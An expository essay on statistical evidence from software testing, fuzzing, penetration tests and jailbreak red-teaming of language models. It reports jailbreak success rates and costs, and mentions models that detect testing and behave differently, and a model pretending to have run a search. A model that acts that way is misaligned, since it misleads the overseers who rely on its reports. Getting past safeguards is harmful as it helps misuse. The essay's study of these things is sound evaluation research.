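∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(t+s) ÷ 1/t = t/(t+s)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of running for another 100 hours and about a one in 100,000 chance of running for another 10^9.

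A flat prior is pessimistic because it puts nearly all its weight on very high failure rates. Most engineers expect their own work to do better. A prior that falls off as e^(−λb) has the same effect as b extra hours of clean testing, so after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one becomes (b+t)/(b+t+s). For that chance to be 50% for 10^9 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, b has to be about 10^9. Almost all the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. There can be good reasons for such a prior, such as a proof or a very simple design, but engineers have to defend them separately. The same formula applies to a long service record offered as proof, with hours of use in place of hours of testing.

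### Kinds of behaviour seen once

The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that no test failed, but tests also show whether the program is still doing things the testers haven't seen before. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, which he credited to Alan Turing. Testers divide the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 200 kinds have each appeared once in 10 million tests, the estimate is 2 × 10^-5, and the next new kind should take about 50,000 more tests to appear.

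This works because any of the 10 million tests, picked at random, could equally have come last. In that position, it would have shown something new only if no other test showed the same kind of behaviour, which is true of exactly 200 tests. The argument holds however many kinds of behaviour there are and however common each one is, but only if all the tests are independent draws from one source.

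Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how much a survey of species has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, treating each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. In the main example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The discovery probability was therefore about 7 × 10^-6, which meant an expected wait of a minute and a half for a new path. Twelve hours later, only 95 paths had come up just once, and the expected wait was 15 minutes. The time since the last new path, which an operator could see without the estimate, is a poor guide to the rate of discovery. It fell from 18 minutes at the first reading to 31 seconds at the second, although discoveries had slowed tenfold.

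Paths seen twice help to estimate how many remain unseen. A formula from ecology estimates the number of unseen kinds as f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 is the number of kinds seen once and f2 is the number seen twice. At 12 hours f2 was 70, and by the formula's estimate about 1,430 paths were missing and the fuzzer had found 78% of the total. At 24 hours the estimate was 98%. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the true figure at 24 hours was below 95%. The estimate is imprecise, but accurate enough for deciding whether to continue testing.

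Böhme then fuzzed six widely used programs, ten times each for 100 hours. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. The final value was also an estimate, because nobody knows the true total. For libxml2, which reads XML, the fuzzer was still finding paths steadily after 100 hours, and its count rose from about 7,700 then to 10,800 after 800 hours. The experiment tested the estimates of paths fairly well, but it did not check estimates of risk against known vulnerabilities.

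Böhme treats the discovery probability as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, since exposing one would count as new behaviour. This is reasonable for vulnerabilities that the fuzzer can detect, but if the inputs are independent, the zero-failure bound is tighter. After 63.6 million inputs without a crash, the upper bound on the chance of a crash is about 5 × 10^-8, less than a hundredth of the discovery probability. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of a program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to trigger.

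### The rising cost of each new vulnerability

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how quickly discoveries slow down, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time took twice as many machines. But each additional vulnerability found within a fixed time multiplied the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor. This pattern would appear if flaws were spread evenly over orders of magnitude of rarity, so that each doubling of the inputs revealed about the same number of new flaws.

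They illustrate this with a company whose fuzzer stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines. The company runs it on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five critical bugs. After the company fixes these, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most five more. An attacker with only 5 million machines should expect to find less than one.

This is encouraging for defenders with large budgets, but the example goes well beyond the data. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded discovery times, as if the fuzzer had run faster. Their charts for vulnerabilities stop at the equivalent of 256 machines. The law also assumes the attacker uses the same fuzzer.

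### The chance that a user meets a new defect

A fuzzer's inputs are nothing like ordinary use, so customers may take a path every day that the fuzzer rarely takes. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to beta testing, in which volunteers try a program before its general release. Each encounter with a defect counts as one draw. If volunteers encountered defects 1,000 times in total, and encountered 20 of those defects only once, the estimate is 2%.

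The paper presents this figure as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect that testing missed, but the bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who wanted a reliable upper limit would have to add a margin for sampling error, as the paper suggests.

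The method also needs counts of actual encounters with defects, such as automatic crash reports. A public bug tracker is unsuitable because people rarely file a bug that somebody else has already filed, so most defects appear once no matter how many users they affect. This is partly why the researchers tested their method only on simulated data. Strictly, the draws should also include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Without them, the method estimates the share of future defect encounters that will involve a new defect, which is usually much higher than the share of users who will encounter one.

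The paper's claim about hidden defects is less convincing. One defect can stop users from reaching others behind it. The paper argues that the estimate automatically covers these hidden defects, since no more users can reach them than reach the first one. This holds only while the first defect remains. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops every volunteer. They all report the same defect, so no defect is reported just once and the estimate is zero. When the developer fixes the crash, users will reach the rest of the program, which nobody has tested.

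### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A safety evaluation of a language model might use 1,000 prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. If all 1,000 answers are acceptable, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by measuring its chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Each prompt has its own probability because a model's answers are partly random. Two prompts may both pass a single test even if the probability is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a trillion for the other. By measuring these probabilities, developers can spot a risk before the model has given a harmful answer.

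Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. To forecast how much worse, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict record floods. It suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ should fall in a straight line as ψ increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Converting this score back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n prompts:

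Q(n) = exp(−c × n^(−k))

The fitted line determines c and k. Suppose the highest probability is 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 10,000. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew a hundredfold, so the formula forecasts 10^-2 for a million prompts and 10^-1 for 100 million.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would reply with a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

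The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, of which 72% were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can therefore expect a useful forecast most of the time and a very bad one sometimes. The errors lean towards caution, since only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

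A model can be risky even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk made from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20.

A model can give the same harmful instructions in many ways, so one fixed sentence is a crude proxy for harmful help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful help. They correctly forecast whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power, and the errors were again small.

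The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, so the experiments do not show that the line stays straight over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion.

### Newer work on rare answers

Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model is able to give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B's 1.6% on single answers but reached 63.9% with 10,000 samples.

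Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter when harmful answers are so rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer because of these mistakes alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge used here made such mistakes less often, at least on that model's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of one thousandth.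 The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

They report that extreme value theory, applied to these estimates, accurately predicted the average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the evaluation set. This supports the 2025 method with evidence from whole answers, whereas most of the earlier results relied on fixed sentences. But they found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how the evaluation prompts are worded.

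Rare failures are hard to measure even with realistic prompts. OpenAI has simulated deployment to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its worst risk scores become more accurate.

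### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these figures apply only to the source of inputs used in testing, whether that is a fuzzer, a group of volunteers or a model that writes prompts. If inputs after release come from a different source, the figures can be badly wrong, even if every test was sound.

The function in the earlier example fails on a single 64-bit number. Testers running a billion random tests a second would need 585 years on average to find it. An attacker who reads the code can see the number and send it on the first try.

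Suppose the inputs in real use come from a different source than the test inputs, but none is more than w times as common in use as it was in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most w times the rate in testing, so the zero-failure bound rises from 3/n to 3w/n. If w is two or three, running two or three times as many tests restores the original bound. But an attacker who always sends the number that triggers the failure makes it 2^64 times as common as it was in the random tests, and no feasible number of tests can compensate for that.

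Even a few attackers can cause most of a program's failures. Suppose a program fails on one ordinary input in a billion, and one input in a million comes from somebody who knows how to break it. The program then fails on about one input in a million, and nearly all of those failures are attacks.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme anticipates the objection that anyone can write a program with a branch that random tests will almost never reach. He replies that the estimates require no assumptions about how likely each behaviour is, and that typical programs don't look like these counterexamples. This is a fair defence of the estimates as forecasts of what a fuzzer will find, but a weak one of them as measures of security, because attackers look for the atypical places. Such places are also not very rare. Many file formats begin with a fixed "magic number", and a program does little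 with a file that lacks it. The Log4Shell attack began with the seven characters `${jndi:`, which seven random bytes would match about once in 72 quadrillion tries.

Modern fuzzers do better than random bytes because they keep inputs that reach new code and build on them. When a fuzzer happens to produce the value needed to pass a check, it can reach a new region of the program. In one of Böhme's runs on the JPEG library, the number of paths jumped from about 2,000 to 2,500 after some 65 hours. Estimates made before such a jump are too low, because the earlier inputs provide no information about the code behind the check.

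Tests of language models can also miss the prompts that attackers use. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. A person who finds a working jailbreak will use it thousands of times, even though the prompt-writing model might never have produced it. The forecast does not estimate that person's chance of success. Beta testing has the opposite bias because volunteers mostly try to use a program, not break it.

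### Spring's critique

Spring's 2023 paper on undiscovered vulnerabilities also concludes that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities that remain. This would apply to a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching 100, marking and releasing them, and catching another 100 later. If 10 of the second catch have marks, the lake has about 1,000 fish. Spring argues that this method fails for vulnerabilities because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the two samples would not be independent.

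The difficulty with crashes is real, but Böhme's estimates mostly avoid it by counting paths, which a program can label automatically. The lack of independence affects the estimates more directly, because a fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes chooses inputs that depend on previous ones. Böhme acknowledges this, and the experiment suggests that the estimates still stabilize given enough time. Spring's conclusion is about right for the flaws that a skilled attacker would look for, but it is too strong for flaws that the fuzzer could easily have triggered and recognized, because a long run that finds no flaws is good evidence that few of those remain.

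### Uses of the estimates

Test figures are reliable for accidental failures as long as the tests resemble ordinary use. For example, a developer can use 300,000 realistic requests to check whether a new version will crash on more than one request in 100,000.

The estimates are also useful for deciding when to stop. Böhme describes meeting a security company whose fuzzer was used in certifying medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each researcher decided, mostly from experience. A certifier could instead require the discovery probability to fall below a stated threshold. This would stop researchers from certifying similar devices after very different amounts of work, though it would not make the devices secure.

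Böhme limits the estimate to attackers who have a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the tester. It gives the chance that such an attacker will find a flaw the tester missed. It covers only flaws that the tester's fuzzer can trigger and recognize. For example, a fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery provides no information about a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. The estimate is still useful within those limits, because public fuzzers are free and many attackers use them.

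A low discovery probability can also be a reason to change the testing method. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Böhme and Falk's results also suggest this, since a single fuzzer comes to need so much computing time for each new discovery. Each new fuzzer generates different inputs and can trigger flaws that the others almost never would.

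Forecasts can help testers of language models decide where to focus their effort. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the measurements on real prompts after release, so that a developer can see the highest elicitation probability rising before a harmful answer appears. This would partly solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, because the sample would include whatever attackers had started to send.

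## Attack exercises before release

Random tests and forecasts give little information about an attacker who studies a system to find its weak points. To get that information, developers pay people to attack the system in a penetration test or red-teaming exercise. The findings depend on who the testers are, how much of the system they can see and how long they have.

### Setting up a penetration test

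Before a penetration test begins, the system's owner and the testers agree on its scope (the machines and programs the testers may attack and the methods they must avoid) and on how much access the testers will have. Testers often probe the running system from outside, without its source code, as Ceccato and Scandariato explain in *Static Analysis and Penetration Testing from the Perspective of Maintenance Teams*. This puts them in the position of an outside attacker, but they may spend days working out something they could have found in the code in minutes. For an open-source library such as Log4j, withholding the code makes little sense, because attackers can read it too. Elder and Williams (2022) tried four methods, including two forms of manual penetration testing, on one open-source medical records system. Automated analysis of the source code found the most vulnerabilities.

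*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in unusual detail. The researchers hired ten professionals to attack a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each tester got an account with a student's permissions, four days of access and a flat fee of $2,000 for about ten hours of work. The rules banned destructive actions and anything outside the listed networks. The testers wrote up each flaw as they found it, and the researchers checked the reports with the university's IT staff, who fixed the flaws before the study came out.

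A flat fee pays testers for their time whether or not they find anything, so it can fund a search of the dull parts of a system as well as the promising ones. A bounty pays only for success, which attracts ambitious attackers but gives them little reason to continue once they have earned the money.

Most penetration tests stop when the time runs out, usually after one or two weeks. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes creative testers who spend so long on one unusual exploit that they can't cover the rest of the system. In the university test, the professionals reported flaws throughout their allotted hours, so the end of the test doesn't show that they had found them all.

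The owner receives a report on the flaws, how serious they are and how to reproduce them. According to Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), testers nearly always keep their findings private under strict non-disclosure agreements. This is one reason there is so little public evidence about how much a good penetration test misses.

### How much testers' findings overlap

One way to estimate what testers miss is to compare reports from several people who tested the same system. The ten professionals at the university found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other 47 were each found by only one or two people.

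The testers' valid reports add up to 69 in the published scores. Eight testers found one of the two common flaws and six found the other, which leaves 55 reports for the remaining 47 flaws. So at least 39 of those flaws must have been found by only one tester each.

The formulas that Böhme borrowed from ecology for fuzzing can also be used here. If 39 of 69 reports describe a flaw that nobody else found, the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is about 57%. With 39 flaws found once and 8 found twice, an estimated 39²/(2 × 8), or about 95, remain unfound. On this estimate, the ten professionals found about a third of the flaws they could have found.

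The estimate is rough, because testers don't choose where to look at random. The network was also so large that two testers might never have examined the same machine. A small program would probably show more overlap. But the conclusion that many flaws remained doesn't depend on the exact number. If the university had hired only one of these testers, it would have learned of at most 13 flaws.

High overlap between testers' findings would be more reassuring than low overlap, but testers who use the same tools can also miss the same flaws. All ten professionals began by scanning the network with standard software. Six of them found a flaw in a server with a modern web page for administrators. An older server had the same flaw, but all ten testers' browsers refused to load its outdated page. None of them found the flaw there, so comparing their reports could not have revealed it. ARTEMIS, an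 AI agent that Lin and colleagues built, found it because it worked from a command line and didn't need a browser.

ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. It still placed second overall, with nine valid findings. An owner who can afford one more tester would probably gain more from someone who works differently than from another person with the same habits, just as running a different fuzzer is often more useful than running the old one for longer.

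### Success per attempt

In an exercise that tests an AI model's safeguards, the organizers usually give the red teamers a list of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and a rule for deciding whether an answer is detailed enough to count as a success. They then report the strength of the safeguards as the share of attempts that succeed, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the money an attacker would have to spend.

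The share of attempts that succeed is the easiest result to measure and to misread. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 300 attempts, that chance is 95%. Attempts on a chatbot take little effort, so a 1% success rate is not much protection against a persistent attacker.

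Real attempts are not independent. The 1% may be an average over 100 different requests, one of which always works and 99 of which never do. An attacker who wants an answer to one of the 99 will then fail however often they try. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more than 63% of the time. Cisco (2026) suggests that developers manually review any model whose success rates for single messages and for longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points.

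The largest current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests and red-teaming contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the models' defences 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

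Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) ever succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and at a success rate of 2.8% per attempt, almost anyone making that many independent attempts would have succeeded at least once. Either most people gave up early or a skilled minority did far better than the rest, so the average success rate isn't a good guide to what one determined expert could do.

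Gray Swan also runs its own set of attacks on each new model. For requests about chemical weapons, one attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the contest's, because an attempt in the contest was a single message, while an attempt here can be a whole conversation.

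### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

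Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. The improvement was much smaller in other areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Davies of the Institute, reports that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The Institute also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The Institute's explanation is that safeguards improve when companies work on them, so a more capable model is not automatically safer.

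The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The number of hours this took is therefore a more informative measure than pass or fail, since every system would have failed. But the hours depend on the tester's experience. The Institute's red teamers are specialists who do this regularly, and it expects a novice would take far longer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

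Hours of work are also the main measure in one of the best-documented red-teaming programmes, run by Anthropic, which published the results in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system tested, a version of Claude with two added filters. One checked what users sent, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples that other models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

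The company invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them revise a report after learning which of its answers had passed. It paid $95,000 in total. From usage logs and surveys, Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

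None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail a model without safeguards would give. When the graders required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful person got answers to six across several reports. Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the automatic grading than on weaknesses in the filters.

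One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The software around the filter was letting through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Fonseca and colleagues had found most of their bugs in similar code around verified components.

The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a large drawback that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic could not have sold a system that refused so much. A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a report on the strength of safeguards means little without the rate at which they refuse harmless requests.

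Willison (2025), a software developer, objected that the organizers counted a jailbreak only if it worked on every question, although one that worked on some of them would also show a worrying gap. The argument for the stricter standard is that a beginner needs reliable help with many steps in a row. If a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a good answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker has no other source of help. Willison's objection is right for someone who already knows nine of the steps and needs only one answer.

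Anthropic then reduced the refusals and, for a week in February 2025, invited the public to try to get a system with these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic later reported that these classifiers added 0.38% to refusals of harmless requests and 23.7% to computing costs.

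*Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* describes the next version, which refused only 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would.

### Cost in money

The price of an attack is easier to compare with an attacker's means than the number of hours it takes. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published prices for jailbreaking four companies' flagship models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They built a toolkit of 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 of these jailbreaks at random, and an experienced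 red teamer assembled another 500.

They tested each jailbreak on eight requests in each area. Those that worked on at least half were tested on a larger set, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72 requests in that area. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
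|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The prices include only the model provider's charges for queries, not the attacker's time, and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A second method estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. This gives between $102 and $206 in four of the five areas, and more than $14,200 in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak. The models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

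FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working across every area tested. The technical report required success in only one area, and it recorded none against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The automatic grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of answers that people checked by hand. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% on average, below the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks against the two weaker models may therefore be well above the published number. The published zeros look more reliable, because a check of 200 random answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models found no successful jailbreaks.

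### When the testers find nothing

When testers find no working attack, the zero-failure bound can be used to estimate the minimum cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 do, and an attacker drawing from the same collection would have to test at least 333 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues multiplied that number by the cost of testing each jailbreak to get a minimum of $14,200.

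The same calculation works for hours of testing. Anthropic's invited red teamers spent at least 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, that rate is probably below 3 in 3,000 hours, so similar testers would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. The public trial produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which fits this estimate, although the system and the questions had changed.

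For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 1,700 hours without a full success give a minimum of only about 570 hours. This minimum is lower because testers spent less time on the newer system, and a bound of this kind can never exceed a third of the search effort, so it doesn't show that the system is weaker. FAR.AI's $14,200 has the same limitation, so it is consistent with a model that would cost $20,000 to break or one that would cost $20 million.

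A null result therefore supports a claim such as "attackers like our testers, using methods like theirs, would need at least this much effort". The effort required depends heavily on who is attacking. The Institute's experts needed hours, not thousands of hours, to break every system they tested, though these were not necessarily the systems in Anthropic's programmes. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since people learn as they go. The public trial had five days without a success, then four successes in the next two days.

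The condition about methods matters just as much for FAR.AI's results. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. They left out methods that search for attacks against a live model because these are expensive, but acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. In 2025, researchers who re-examined published defences found that most failed once attackers adapted to them. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that common jailbreaks no longer work on them, but weak evidence of how either model would fare against an attacker with weeks to study it.

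### The value of a higher cost

Safeguards can be useful even if experts can break every system. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming easily and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. Most people who might misuse a model are also not experts, and a safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break may stop them altogether.

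Slow attacks are also easier to notice. Anthropic points out that during its public trial it left the filters unchanged and gave participants an automatic grader. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters, and attackers would have to try an answer to learn whether it was correct. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the leaderboard, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse. The results for the two strongest models are a reason to be less pessimistic.

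Raising the cost of attacking a model helps less when the attacker has alternatives. Someone who would have to spend more than $14,200 to attack one model can switch to another that costs $58 to attack, if it is capable enough for the purpose. Strengthening the best-defended model further does not prevent this. A high cost also deters a government or a wealthy group less than a person acting alone.

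An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, and after that anyone who has a copy can use it until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Until they have one, some of the jailbreaks they find will stay unfixed, and other people will be able to use them.

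## How test conditions differ from real use

Testers examine one version of a system, in one setup, for a limited time. After release, the developer keeps changing the system, customers connect it to other software, and many more people use it in many more ways. Many AI models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

### Changes after the test

Developers keep fixing bugs and adjusting settings after the tests. The makers of AI models also rewrite the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rate of a misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one model than it changed from that model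 to the next. Updated instructions and shifts in what users asked for may each explain some of this. A rate measured at release can therefore soon be out of date, even if nobody replaces the model.

Customers can change a model too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a company that repeated only the benchmarks after such a change would have missed the increase in errors.

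### Tools, data and other programs

A model that can only write text has few ways to do damage, but it has many more once a customer gives it an email account, a folder of company files or permission to run programs. Testers can't reproduce every customer's set-up, and small differences between the test and the live service can matter a great deal.

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took the opening parts of conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from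 differences between the test software and the live service, not from differences in the conversations. Without those software differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

AI agents that write code are harder to test this way, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. For these agents, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and a third model to pick which sessions were real. At first, the third model picked the simulated session over the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate of guessing, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI has all of these for its own staff's work, but an outside tester usually has none of them.

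### The size and variety of use

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

The forecasts also cover only inputs like those in the sample, and Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. When they replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even recent conversations can't include what people will try with a new model's added abilities.

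Bengio and colleagues give examples of failures that the tests didn't cover. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

### The time attackers have

Five testers working full time for two weeks put in 400 hours. If 1,000 people each spend an hour a week attacking the released product, they exceed that total in less than three days, and they can continue for years. They can also use methods invented after the test.

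### The evaluation gap

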